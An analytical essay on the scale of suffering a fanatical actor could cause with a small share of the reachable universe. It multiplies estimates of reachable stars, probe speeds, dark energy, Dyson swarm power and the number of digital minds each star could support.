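# How much suffering a fanatical actor could create with a small share of the reachable universe

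## The claim and the quantities it depends on

Longtermism is the view that the effects of present actions on the far future matter a great deal morally, because many more lives may lie ahead than have gone before. Longtermist writers have mostly asked how good the future could become if civilisation survives and spreads beyond Earth. Fewer writers have asked how much suffering a civilisation with the energy of many stars could contain, and which actors, such as ideological fanatics, might want to cause it.

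*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al., 2026) argues that fanatics could cause "astronomical suffering" even if they "control merely 1% of the accessible universe". The accessible universe, which other writers call the affectable universe, is the part of space that something leaving Earth today could ever reach. "Astronomical" has a fairly specific meaning in this literature, namely vastly more suffering than Earth has contained so far. The claim therefore compares the suffering fanatics could create using one percent of the reachable resources with all the suffering in Earth's history. The paper gives no calculation to support it. Checking the claim requires multiplying several quantities, some of which are known far better than others.

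### Why a small share is reassuring today

Althaus and his co-authors count Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the three authoritarian states clearly under fanatical rule today. Together these states have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its GDP. Althaus and his co-authors find this comforting, because regimes with so little can do only limited damage, but they doubt that such a small share would be as reassuring in the far future. Their hypothetical 1% is close to present levels, at twice the fanatical regimes' current share of world GDP and half their share of population.

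Harm depends on the absolute amount of resources an actor can use, and a constant share of a growing total is a growing amount. Let E be the total resources of all countries on Earth today, R the future total, and f the fanatical actor's share. The actor then commands f × R, which exceeds E once R is more than 1/f times E. For a share of 1%, the total has to grow more than a hundredfold. For a share of one part in a million, it has to grow more than a millionfold. The sun gives off about two billion times the energy that falls on Earth, so a civilisation that captured most of the output of one such star would pass both thresholds.

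Proportion still matters in one respect, because it affects relative power. An actor with 1% faces others with 99%, who might intervene. The paper gives several reasons why they might not. Defence may take far fewer resources than attack, especially across interstellar distances; North Korea, with a GDP of about $30 billion, already deters far richer states. Norms of sovereignty and tolerance discourage intervention, and outsiders may doubt that software victims can suffer. Revolt from within would also be unlikely. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the regimes in North Korea and Iran have lasted since 1948 and 1979. Advanced AI could strengthen surveillance and repression, and radical life extension could let a ruling group stay in power indefinitely.

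These are decent reasons to think that fanatics who hold a share could keep it, but weaker reasons to think they will get one. Althaus and his co-authors cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users in January 2026 gave a 74% probability that transformative AI will arrive in a world with several competing powers, up from roughly 50% in 2024. That forecast doesn't cover whether any of those powers would be fanatical. Althaus and his co-authors think it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI. A fanatical actor would more plausibly gain its share through a coup in a leading country, stolen technology, or an ideology that does not yet have much of a following. Althaus and his co-authors think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to win outright, and they treat the 1% case as a middle ground between the two. They also warn against disempowering fanatics regardless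 of the consequences, since that would itself invite conflict.

Even if the present were a guide, the right share to use would be somewhat uncertain, because it depends on whether we count regimes or people. Using support for ideological violence in surveys as a proxy, the paper estimates that 500 million to 1 billion people, or 6–12% of humanity, could reasonably count as ideological fanatics, though it calls this estimate highly uncertain. If a future settlement divided resources equally per person, the relevant share would be this percentage of people, which is well above 1%.

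### Who counts as a fanatical actor

A fanatical actor here means a person, group or regime that is absolutely certain of its moral views, hates an out-group it regards as evil, and is ready to use any means, including extreme violence. (Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something unrelated, the willingness to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs dominate a choice.) The definition requires all three traits. Althaus and his co-authors imagine a "Bayesian Nazi", who is less than fully certain of his Nazi beliefs and so might still change his mind. Someone without the hatred has no motive for mass harm, and someone who hates but refuses violence would not carry it out. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence and rejected violence.

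Malevolent actors are a different type: people high in what psychologists call dark traits, which are narcissism, Machiavellianism (a habit of cold manipulation), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse) and sadism. An earlier note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, distinguishes the two types by motive. A sadist may enjoy inflicting suffering, whereas a fanatic may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good, and "wrongdoers" can come to mean nearly everyone outside the faith or the party. A malevolent person may also have no real ideology, as with the serial killer Ted Bundy. Many fanatics will die for their cause, which self-centred people rarely do. The two types overlap most among leaders. Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot led fanatical movements and also showed strong dark traits, while many of their followers were ordinary people looking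 for meaning and certainty.

Actors who merely want power or wealth can also cause great suffering. The paper lists Leopold II's Congo Free State among the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800 and attributes it mainly to greed. But for such actors, suffering is a means or a by-product. Once their position is secure, they have little reason to use resources to make others suffer, and they might stop in exchange for something they want more. A fanatic who thinks the suffering is deserved has a reason to keep using resources to inflict it. Some people do endorse extreme punishment without end in surveys, though answering a survey question doesn't require them to give anything up.

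The historical record gives this distinction some support. Althaus and his co-authors judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and they attribute about 174 million deaths, 69% of all deaths from mass violence in that period, to fanatical actors. They acknowledge that these classifications involve judgement calls. They count only intentional killing, which excludes most famine and disease, because they think intentional deaths reveal terminal preferences (what an agent wants for its own sake) and that these preferences will matter more as technology improves. A civilisation that can cure disease and prevent hunger will contain mostly what its powerful members want it to contain. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that the powerful will remove suffering they do not want, which is far from guaranteed when doing so takes resources they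 want for other things.

### Suffering risks

In a 2016 article, Althaus and the philosopher Lukas Gloor defined an s-risk (suffering risk) as a risk of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far exceeding all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. This definition excludes most things people would call catastrophes. Replying to a reader who considered wild-animal suffering the greater worry, Althaus pointed out that even the suffering of all wild animals is not an s-risk at its present scale. It would become one if someone spread ecosystems to other star systems and refused to let anyone relieve the animals there.

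Writers on s-risks sort them by how the suffering arises. Natural suffering occurs without any agent causing it, as in the lives of most wild animals. Incidental suffering is a side effect of something an agent wants, for instance if a regime ran large numbers of sentient programs as cheap labour under conditions that happened to be agonising. Agential suffering is caused deliberately, out of hatred or a belief in punishment, or during a conflict, as when one side carries out a threat.

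The same outcome can fall under more than one heading. Settlers who carry wild animals to other planets because they love nature cause suffering incidentally. Althaus thinks such people would often accept a deal that kept the ecosystem but removed the suffering, because they never valued the suffering. He expects fanatics to refuse deals of this kind. He and his co-authors also consider it plausible that agential s-risks account for most of the expected harm in the long-term future. Whether they do depends partly on the intensity and scale of each kind of suffering. Deliberate suffering can be far more intense per victim, and an actor can design it to use resources efficiently, but incidental suffering might also occur across the other 99% of the universe.

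### Minds, seconds and powers of ten

Deaths are a poor measure of suffering. Althaus and his co-authors use them for the past because historians can count them, but give North Korea as an example of what the count leaves out. A few hundred thousand people have died there in recent decades, while most of its 26 million inhabitants live in misery. A future actor bent on punishment might also prefer to keep its victims alive.

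A better unit is the mind-second, one second of one mind's experience. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so an 80-year life is roughly 2.5 billion mind-seconds, and a year in the life of eight billion people is about 2.5 × 10^17. Mind-seconds include all kinds of experience, so calculating an amount of suffering also requires specifying how much of that experience is painful and how painful it is. Adding up mind-seconds across victims also assumes that suffering can be summed, so that two people in equal pain for an hour together suffer twice as much as one. Many people accept this for small numbers but become less sure as the numbers grow, and some philosophers reject it altogether.

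The large estimates rely on digital minds, which run on computers instead of biological brains. A digital mind could be a detailed software copy of a human brain, called a whole brain emulation, or an artificial system with no human original. Humans need air, food and somewhere to live, while digital minds need only hardware and energy, so a star's output could support many more digital minds than humans. The estimates also assume that digital minds could have experiences, including painful ones, which nobody has shown. If they cannot, a fanatical actor could inflict suffering only on biological beings, and the number of victims per star would be far smaller.

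A digital mind might run a thousand times faster than a brain, and would then have a thousand seconds of experience for each second of clock time. The simplest way to account for this is to count such a mind as a thousand minds running at human speed. Duration can then be measured in clock time, so that speed is counted only once.

Because the numbers are so large, writers compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousand is 10^3, three orders of magnitude above one, and 1% is 10^-2, two orders below. Powers of ten are multiplied by adding their exponents, so 10^9 times 10^-2 is 10^7. Estimates in this field are often uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of two hardly matters.

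### The product

The suffering that a fanatical actor could cause is then a chain of multiplications:

suffering = share × reachable stars × minds per star × suffering fraction × intensity × duration

or, in symbols, S = f × N × m × d × i × t. The suffering fraction d is the part of its share that the actor spends on producing suffering, as opposed to defence, expansion or the comfort of its own members. Intensity i is a weight: it equals 1 for some chosen reference level of pain, and 10 for pain that counts as ten times as bad. The result is in mind-seconds at the reference level.

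| Factor | Unit | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Share (f) | fraction of reachable resources | politics and the balance of power |
| Reachable stars (N) | number of stars | physics: the expansion of the universe and the speed of travel |
| Minds per star (m) | human-speed minds running at once | physics for the energy supply; neuroscience and philosophy of mind for what one mind requires |
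| Suffering fraction (d) | fraction of the actor's share | psychology: what the actor wants and how much it will give up for it |
| Intensity (i) | weight relative to a reference pain | philosophy of mind for how bad an experience can be; psychology for how bad the actor would make it |
| Duration (t) | seconds of clock time | physics for the upper limit; politics and psychology for whether the actor keeps going |

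The formula also gives the smallest share with which an actor could match all the suffering in history. If H is that suffering, in the same unit, the share is H divided by the product of the other five factors. Suppose, for illustration, that an actor with the entire affectable universe could produce 10^20 times as much suffering as history contains. A share of 1% would still produce 10^18 times as much, and a share of 10^-20 would match history. Reducing the share from the whole universe to 1% lowers the total by only two orders of magnitude, so the 1% in the original claim does very little to limit the harm if the other factors are anywhere near that large. The suffering fraction could limit it much more, since an actor that used a millionth of its resources for punishment, instead of all of them, would lower the total by six orders of magnitude.

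The factors partly depend on one another, so setting each one to its highest possible value would overstate the result. A star contains a fixed amount of energy, and an actor that used it faster would run more minds for a shorter time. More intense suffering might require larger or more complex minds, so the same energy would support fewer of them. Hatred probably makes other factors rise together, since an actor that spends a large fraction of its resources on suffering is also likely to make it severe and prolonged.

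Uncertainty about whether digital minds can suffer needs separate treatment, because most of the estimated suffering depends on it. Giving a 10% probability to digital minds being able to suffer reduces the expected amount of suffering by only a factor of ten, which is small next to the other uncertainties. But it also means there is a 90% chance that only biological victims count and the huge figure is wrong. The expected amount of suffering can therefore be enormous even when the most likely amount is far smaller.

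## How many galaxies and stars could be reached

The number of reachable stars, N in the formula, depends mostly on physics and engineering. The accelerating expansion of space limits this number. Distance alone would not, because a probe can cross any fixed distance given enough time.

### Why there is an edge

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The usual explanation is that the space between galaxies is stretching. Over short distances, gravity holds galaxies and small groups of galaxies together. The Milky Way belongs to the Local Group, a group of 55 galaxies, and everything outside it is getting farther away. In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. Cosmologists attribute this to dark energy, an unknown component that makes up about two-thirds of the energy in the universe. In the standard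 model of cosmology, ΛCDM, the density of dark energy never changes, and distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years.

On a map of where every galaxy is today, the galaxies would keep their places as space stretches, but each light year on the map would stand for a longer and longer real distance. Light still covers one real light year per year, so it would cross the map more and more slowly. If distances were already doubling every 12 billion years, light leaving Earth now would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, and half as much in each 12 billion years as in the 12 billion before. The sum 8.7 + 4.3 + 2.2 + … never exceeds 17.3 billion light years, however long the light travels.

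The universe's expansion has not yet settled into steady doubling, and *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) puts the actual limit on how far we could travel at 16.5 billion light years. Since nothing travels faster than light, the part of the universe we could affect (the "affectable universe") is a sphere of that radius around Earth.

The observable universe is much larger than the affectable universe, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years. It contains everything whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago. Much of that light set out when galaxies were far closer together, so it has passed more of them than light leaving today ever will. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, the affectable universe holds less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable one. Ord estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and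 10^23 stars.

The affectable universe also shrinks over time. About three galaxies become unreachable every year, which amounts to thousands of stars per second but only one part in five billion of the total. Waiting ten million years would put about 0.2% of the galaxies out of reach, waiting a billion years about 20%, and waiting ten billion years about 80%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group would be left. An actor could therefore take millions of years to secure its share with almost no loss in the number of galaxies it could reach.

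The expansion of the universe also limits what outsiders could do about a fanatical actor. A ship can travel out and return only within half the radius of the reachable universe, a region of about 2 billion galaxies. After 150 billion years, no group of galaxies could affect any other, so an actor that still controlled one would be permanently safe from outside intervention.

### Probes that copy themselves

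In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out what it would take to send something to every reachable galaxy. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, considers machines that nobody can build yet but that known physics allows. A civilisation would send small self-replicating probes rather than settlers. The probes would land on an asteroid or planet, build copies of themselves from local material, and then spread through the galaxy.

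In the plan, automated factories first take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the sun. Each new collector supplies energy for mining more material, so the process speeds up and takes about 31 years. Fixed launchers, such as long electromagnetic guns, then fire probes directly at their target galaxies. Each probe carries a rocket, used only for braking at the other end, and a payload consisting of a 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg justify that mass partly by comparison with an acorn, which weighs about a gram and grows into a tree.

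Armstrong and Sandberg consider three kinds of braking rocket. A 35-tonne fission probe could stop from 50% of the speed of light, a 15-tonne fusion probe from 80%, and a 5-kilogram antimatter probe from 99%. They allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because dust would destroy most of the fastest ones. Launching the fusion probes takes the most energy, about 1.4 × 10^30 joules. If the swarm captures a third of the sun's output and the launchers lose half of what they receive, supplying that energy takes six hours. With 500-tonne replicators, an upper bound taken from a conservative 1980 design, it takes about 11,400 years.

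A group that wanted only one galaxy would need far less energy. Launching two fusion probes would take about 3.6 × 10^21 joules, including the launcher's losses, or roughly ten years of humanity's current energy use. Armstrong and Sandberg expect small groups, such as some religious groups, criminals and oppressed minorities, to try this as energy becomes more plentiful. A few probes sent fast enough towards the edge of the affectable universe could be impossible to catch. A fanatical movement might get a share this way without winning a war or taking part in any negotiation. Armstrong and Sandberg also suggest that the dominant civilisation could try to prevent this by sending its own probes everywhere first.

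### How much depends on speed

According to Ord, the number of galaxies a probe can reach is proportional to the cube of its speed, provided that it maintains that speed, for instance by stopping along the way to accelerate again. A probe that maintains half the speed of light can reach galaxies up to half as far away as light can, and so an eighth of the volume. At a tenth of the speed of light, it can reach a thousandth. A probe that coasts loses speed relative to the galaxies it passes, because the expansion of space reduces its momentum. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that probes coast, so the range they calculate falls more steeply as launch speed decreases.

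| Speed (fraction of light speed) | Galaxies at constant speed, from Ord's rule | Galaxies for coasting probes, from Armstrong and Sandberg |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 19 billion | 4.13 billion |
| 80% | 10 billion | 762 million |
| 50% | 2.5 billion | 116 million |
| 10% | 20 million | – |
| 2% | 160,000 | – |

Slowing from 99% to 50% of light speed reduces the number of reachable galaxies by a factor of about 8 at constant speed and about 36 for coasting probes. The two columns also differ because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. Leaving out faint galaxies reduces the star count less than the galaxy count, since faint galaxies have fewer stars. The last row is only a rough guide because, below about 2% of light speed, the total depends on how galaxies happen to be distributed around the Milky Way.

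Differences in speed could therefore lower N by a factor of 100,000 from the top of the table to the bottom, a larger change than the factor of 100 from reducing the fanatical actor's share from everything to 1%.

### What a share contains

With 20 billion galaxies and Ord's range for the stars, shares convert as follows.

| Share | Galaxies | Stars |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 million | 10^19 to 10^21 |
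| One millionth | 20,000 | 10^15 to 10^17 |
| One billionth | 20 | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| 5 × 10^-11 | 1 | 5 × 10^10 to 5 × 10^12 |
| 10^-21 to 10^-23 | – | 1 |

The lower end of the range for stars is safer to use. Armstrong and Sandberg give about 5 × 10^22 stars for the whole visible universe, and 4.5% of that is roughly 2 × 10^21. They estimate that the Milky Way has 250 billion stars, but the upper end of Ord's range would require the average galaxy to have about twenty times as many.

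Even at the lower total, dividing the stars equally among the eight billion people now alive would give each person about 125 billion, half as many as the Milky Way contains. A single fanatic would then own so many stars that the size of a fanatical faction would matter much less.

### Whether the probes would work

Nobody has built a machine that can copy itself from raw rock, let alone one that still works after billions of years in space. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that most steps in their plan have alternatives. A probe might brake with a magnetic sail instead of a rocket, for example, and a heavier replicator would only make the launch take longer.

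Armstrong and Sandberg regard dust and rocket efficiency as their most vulnerable assumptions. The number of probes needed per galaxy rises exponentially with the density of dangerous dust. At 99% of light speed, about 31 probes must be sent to each of the farthest galaxies for one to survive. If there were ten times as much large dust, the number would be 31^10, or nearly 10^15 probes per galaxy. They say that reaching anything outside the Local Group would then become problematic. The rocket mass needed also rises steeply with the speed from which a probe must stop. A fission rocket that stops a 30-gram replicator from half the speed of light weighs 31 tonnes, but one that stops it from 80% weighs 32 million tonnes.

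Slower travel eases both constraints, because slower collisions do less damage and braking takes less fuel. The case that some other galaxies could be reached is therefore much stronger than the case that nearly all 20 billion could be. It still rests on calculations, and no experiment has tested whether a machine can survive the journey.

### Whether others would get there first

If other civilisations are also expanding, they will occupy part of the reachable volume. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now from about 2.6 million galaxies. We see no sign of any such probes, so expanding civilisations may be very rare or good at hiding.

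*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson et al., 2021) argues that alien civilisations are rare but not absent. Many stars will burn for trillions of years, so on some assumptions nearly all advanced life should appear long after us. The paper explains our early arrival by supposing that "grabby" civilisations, which expand quickly and transform whatever they occupy, will soon fill the universe and prevent later civilisations from arising. Its model implies that each grabby civilisation eventually occupies between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

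This would reduce N by a factor of between about 700 and 200,000, and 1% of humanity's share would be between 1,000 and 300,000 galaxies. The argument depends on the premise that our date of arrival needs explaining. If planets around small, long-lived stars rarely produce advanced life, humanity is not so early, and the estimate loses much of its support. The argument is still a serious reason not to assume that all 20 billion galaxies would be available to humanity.

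### Whether dark energy is fading

The edge at 16.5 billion light years assumes that dark energy is constant, and recent measurements give some reason to doubt that. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps the positions of millions of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe made galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers use that distance to measure how fast space expanded at different times. *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this kind and their implications for cosmological models.

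The strength of the evidence against constant dark energy depends on the data used. Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, a Czech news report, puts it at 2.3 standard deviations for DESI alone, 3.1 with measurements of the afterglow of the Big Bang, and 2.8 to 4.2 once exploding stars are included. Physicists usually require five before they claim a discovery. According to mosregtoday.ru's *Иллюзия новой физики*, Samsuzzaman Afroz and Suvodip Mukherjee found that one set of exploding stars fits poorly with the DESI data, and that the signal weakens once the analysis allows for the mismatch. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise DESI result in July 2026 moved one piece of the evidence back towards the standard model.

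Cosmologists still disagree about whether the universe's expansion differs from the standard prediction. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans as "very convinced" that it may, while George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. The final results of the separate Dark Energy Survey also don't perfectly fit the standard theory (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). DESI's full five-year analysis is expected in 2027, according to Centrum.cz.

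Even if dark energy is confirmed to be changing, that would not necessarily remove the limit on how many galaxies could be reached. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, which is –1 if dark energy is constant. Ord explains that if w settles anywhere between –1 and –1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and only a finite number of galaxies is reachable. That number might be larger than 20 billion, but doubling the radius of the reachable region would multiply it by only eight. If w rose above –1/3, acceleration would stop and the limit would disappear. Ord doubts that this would give anyone unlimited resources, because most matter may decay before a traveller arrives and other civilisations would eventually block the way.

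Two possible futures for dark energy would eventually end any suffering, as well as change how far an actor could reach. If w stayed below –1, expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms. If dark energy faded enough for gravity to take over, the universe could collapse. DESI's map covers the past 11 billion years, so it cannot by itself show what will happen over the next hundred billion.

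### If expansion stops at home

If intergalactic travel proved impossible and civilisation stayed in the Milky Way, there would be 250 billion stars to divide. The affectable universe has at least four billion times as many. Slow ships would be enough to settle the galaxy, and Armstrong and Sandberg cite estimates that this would take 50 million to a billion years. A fanatical actor with 1% of the galaxy's stars would have 2.5 billion, one with a millionth would have 250,000, and one with a billionth would have 250.

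If nobody ever leaves the solar system, the actors would be dividing only the Sun's light. A 1% share would be about 20 million times the sunlight that falls on Earth. A one-billionth share would still be about twice the sunlight that falls on Earth, or some 30,000 times the power that humanity uses today.

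## How many minds one star could support

The number of minds per star, m in the formula, equals the star's usable power divided by the power each mind needs. Astronomers know the Sun's output precisely, but the power a mind needs is far less certain because it depends on how efficient computers could become and how much computing a mind requires.

### From starlight to usable power

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that starlight is most of the useful energy in a planetary system. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with enough material to use nearly all of this light, an arrangement now called a Dyson sphere. According to *Dust to Dust* (2026), no solid structure of that size could survive, so current versions are swarms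 of separate satellites. Each satellite has a panel facing the star and a radiator on the other side to shed waste heat. A swarm could grow without a central plan, as many independent groups added collectors to meet their own needs.

Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, calculated how much of a star's power a swarm could use. Satellites on random orbits shade one another. If their combined area is A, and a sphere at their distance from the star has area S, they catch a fraction 1 – e^(–A/S) of the light. They catch 63% if their combined area equals the sphere's, 86% if it is twice as large, and 95% if it is three times as large. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, an ideal engine could turn about 95% of the captured energy into useful work, and a less ideal type could turn nearly 80%. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed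 a swarm that captures only a third of the Sun's output. A third and nine-tenths differ by less than a factor of three, which hardly matters here.

Building and maintaining the swarm would be harder. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at the Earth's distance from the Sun would have about the same mass as the Earth. Humanity has so far put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

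The satellites could also destroy one another. *Ground to Dust* (2025) finds that once orbits start to cross, fragments from each collision hit further satellites until the whole swarm is dust. In a dense swarm with random orbits, collisions could begin within about one orbit. Jupiter's gravity would destroy even a well-ordered swarm at the Earth's distance within a few hundred thousand years, unless the builders maintained the swarm or removed Jupiter. However, *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable* (2026) finds orbits in which suitable reflectors stay stable without active control, and suggests stacking the orbits in parallel planes to reduce collisions. An actor that wanted its victims to suffer for billions of years would probably still need machinery to keep the swarm in repair.

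### Hardware as efficient as a brain

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. If engineers could build hardware that ran a mind on the same power, the Sun's full output would support

3.8 × 10^26 ÷ 20 ≈ 2 × 10^25 minds,

or about 2.5 million billion times the number of people alive today.

This is the simplest of the three conversions, and in some ways the safest. Brains exist, so we know that 20 watts can power at least one kind of mind. The calculation also needs no estimate of how much computing a brain does. But it assumes that engineers could match the brain's energy efficiency in an artificial material, and that the resulting machine would have experiences.

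### Hardware like today's chips

The second conversion uses existing computers. An AI accelerator sold in 2026 performs very roughly 3 × 10^12 floating-point operations per joule when fully loaded. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fixed number of significant digits. Chips do more of them per joule when the numbers have fewer digits. At that efficiency, the Sun's output would power about 10^39 operations per second.

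The number of minds also depends on how many of these operations each mind needs. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do, and suggests that between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second is enough. Another method scales up from artificial systems that approximate a part of the brain, such as the visual cortex. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

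If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second, running it on today's chips would take about 330 watts, about 17 times as much as a brain uses, and the Sun could support about 10^24 such minds. The Sun could support 10^26 minds if each needed 10^13 operations per second, or 10^22 if each needed 10^17. At 10^21 operations per second, each mind would need the output of a medium-sized power station, and the Sun could support only about 10^18 minds.

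These figures are loose for several reasons. Carlsmith says that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers. He also estimates the computing needed to perform tasks as well as a brain, and faithfully copying a particular person could take more. Real computers rarely do arithmetic at full speed, because they spend much of their time and energy moving data to and from memory.

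### Landauer's limit

The third conversion asks what physics would allow. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has a minimum energy cost. A bit of memory is a physical object with two possible states, such as a capacitor that is either charged or empty. Erasing the bit means forcing it into one particular state whatever it held before. This halves the number of states the memory could be in, which lowers its entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. Heat Q flowing into surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. Therefore Q/T must be at least k ln 2, and

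Q ≥ kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, and the Sun could power about 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second. At 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the background radiation that fills space, the energy per bit falls to 2.6 × 10^-23 joules. A forum post, *The theoretical computational limit of the Solar System*, uses that temperature and gets 1.47 × 10^49 bits per second.

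A floating-point operation consists of many simpler logical steps. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, a mind that needs 10^15 operations per second would use 3 milliwatts at room temperature, and the Sun could support about 10^29 such minds. Today's chips use around 100,000 times as much energy per operation.

Wright's analysis shows why the room-temperature figure is more realistic than the colder one. A swarm must radiate away all the energy it absorbs, and a smaller surface must be hotter to do this. To run at 2.7 kelvin, the swarm would need a radius of about a third of a light year. Its area would be more than 400 million times that of a swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and at one centimetre thick it would contain more matter than a thousand Suns. Doubling the material raises the rate of computation by only about 20%, so builders would probably stop long before reaching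 that size.

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that destroy information. A computer could instead store every intermediate result, copy out the answer, and run the whole calculation backwards to return to its starting state. Such reversible computing erases nothing, so it has no minimum energy use per step. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that preparing blank memory and correcting errors still require some erasure. But nobody knows how little erasure would be enough, so 10^29 is not a true upper limit. Landauer's limit also does not show that anyone could build a machine that came close to it.

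Carlsmith also applies the limit to the brain. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts can power at most about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, so its processing cannot involve more than that if it is irreversible. This is part of why he doubts that a mind needs more than 10^21 operations per second, although he does not consider the argument conclusive.

### Why published estimates differ

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a figure of 10^42 operations per second for a computer powered by one star, taken from Robert Bradbury's work. He assumed that a brain requires 10^17 operations per second, which gives 10^25 minds. This is almost the same as the result for brain-like hardware, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Bostrom's figures imply a computer that performs about a thousand times as many operations per joule as a 2026 chip, and a brain that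 requires a hundred times as many operations per second as Carlsmith thinks is probably enough.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom assumed that hardware close to Landauer's limit could perform 10^47 operations per second per star, and that an emulated mind needs 10^18 operations per second. One star could then support 10^29 minds at once. Over all reachable stars and the time they shine, this comes to at least 10^85 operations, or 10^58 emulated human lives, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion guide to the book.

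| Estimate | Operations per second, per star | Operations per second, per mind | Minds per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 chips, Carlsmith's central value | 10^39 | 10^15 | 10^24 |
| Hardware as efficient as a brain | – | – | 2 × 10^25 |
| Bostrom, 2003 | 10^42 | 10^17 | 10^25 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 10^47 | 10^18 | 10^29 |
| Landauer's limit at 300 K, 1,000 bits per operation | 10^44 | 10^15 | 10^29 |
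| Landauer's limit at 2.7 K, one bit per operation | 10^49 | 10^15 | 10^34 |

Most of the spread comes from hardware efficiency, which varies by a factor of ten billion between the first row of the table and the last. The computation a mind needs varies by a factor of a thousand in the table, and by much more over Carlsmith's full range. Some writers count one bit erasure as an operation, while others count a whole multiplication, and this difference alone can change the answer by a factor of a thousand or more.

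Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writers often reuse earlier numbers. For example, Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* uses Bostrom's figure of 10^42 operations per second per star, and a deliberately rough count of 100 operations per second for each of the brain's synapses. It gets 10^25 minds per star, although the inputs it lists give 10^26.

A reasonable central estimate is that one star could support 10^25 digital minds, though anything from 10^22 to 10^29 is defensible. Supporting 10^25 would require large improvements on present hardware only if a mind needs more computing than Carlsmith expects, and it is far from the limits of physics.

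These numbers are for a star like the Sun, and most stars are dimmer. But Sandberg and his co-authors note that the total energy a star emits in its lifetime is proportional to its mass, and the average star has 0.7 times the mass of the Sun. A dim star would therefore support fewer minds at once but for much longer, so the total over its lifetime would be similar.

### Material, memory and heat

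Matter may run out before energy does. If each of 2 × 10^25 machines weighed as much as a human brain, about 1.4 kilograms, together they would weigh nearly five times as much as the Earth, and more than the Sun's four rocky planets combined. But Sandberg and colleagues estimate that planets and other solid or liquid bodies have about a seven-hundredth of the mass of the stars, which for a star like the Sun would be nearly 500 Earth masses. In our solar system, most of that matter is in Jupiter, and much of it is unsuitable for making computers.

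Memory could be a tighter constraint. According to Carlsmith, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of all the connections in his simulation of a brain-sized network. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the network's anatomy at every time step. Present-day hard drives that hold 10,000 terabytes weigh a couple of hundred kilograms, so storing that much for each of 2 × 10^25 minds would take drives with about twice the mass of Jupiter.

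Denser memory would remove this problem. *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects* (Anders Sandberg, 1999) cites a molecular design that uses about ten atoms per bit and would hold around 5 × 10^21 bits in a cubic centimetre. At that density, 10,000 terabytes would weigh less than a tenth of a milligram, and the memory for all 2 × 10^25 minds would weigh less than a millionth as much as the Earth. The number of minds one star could support therefore depends on whether such memory can be manufactured and read quickly, which nobody has demonstrated at scale.

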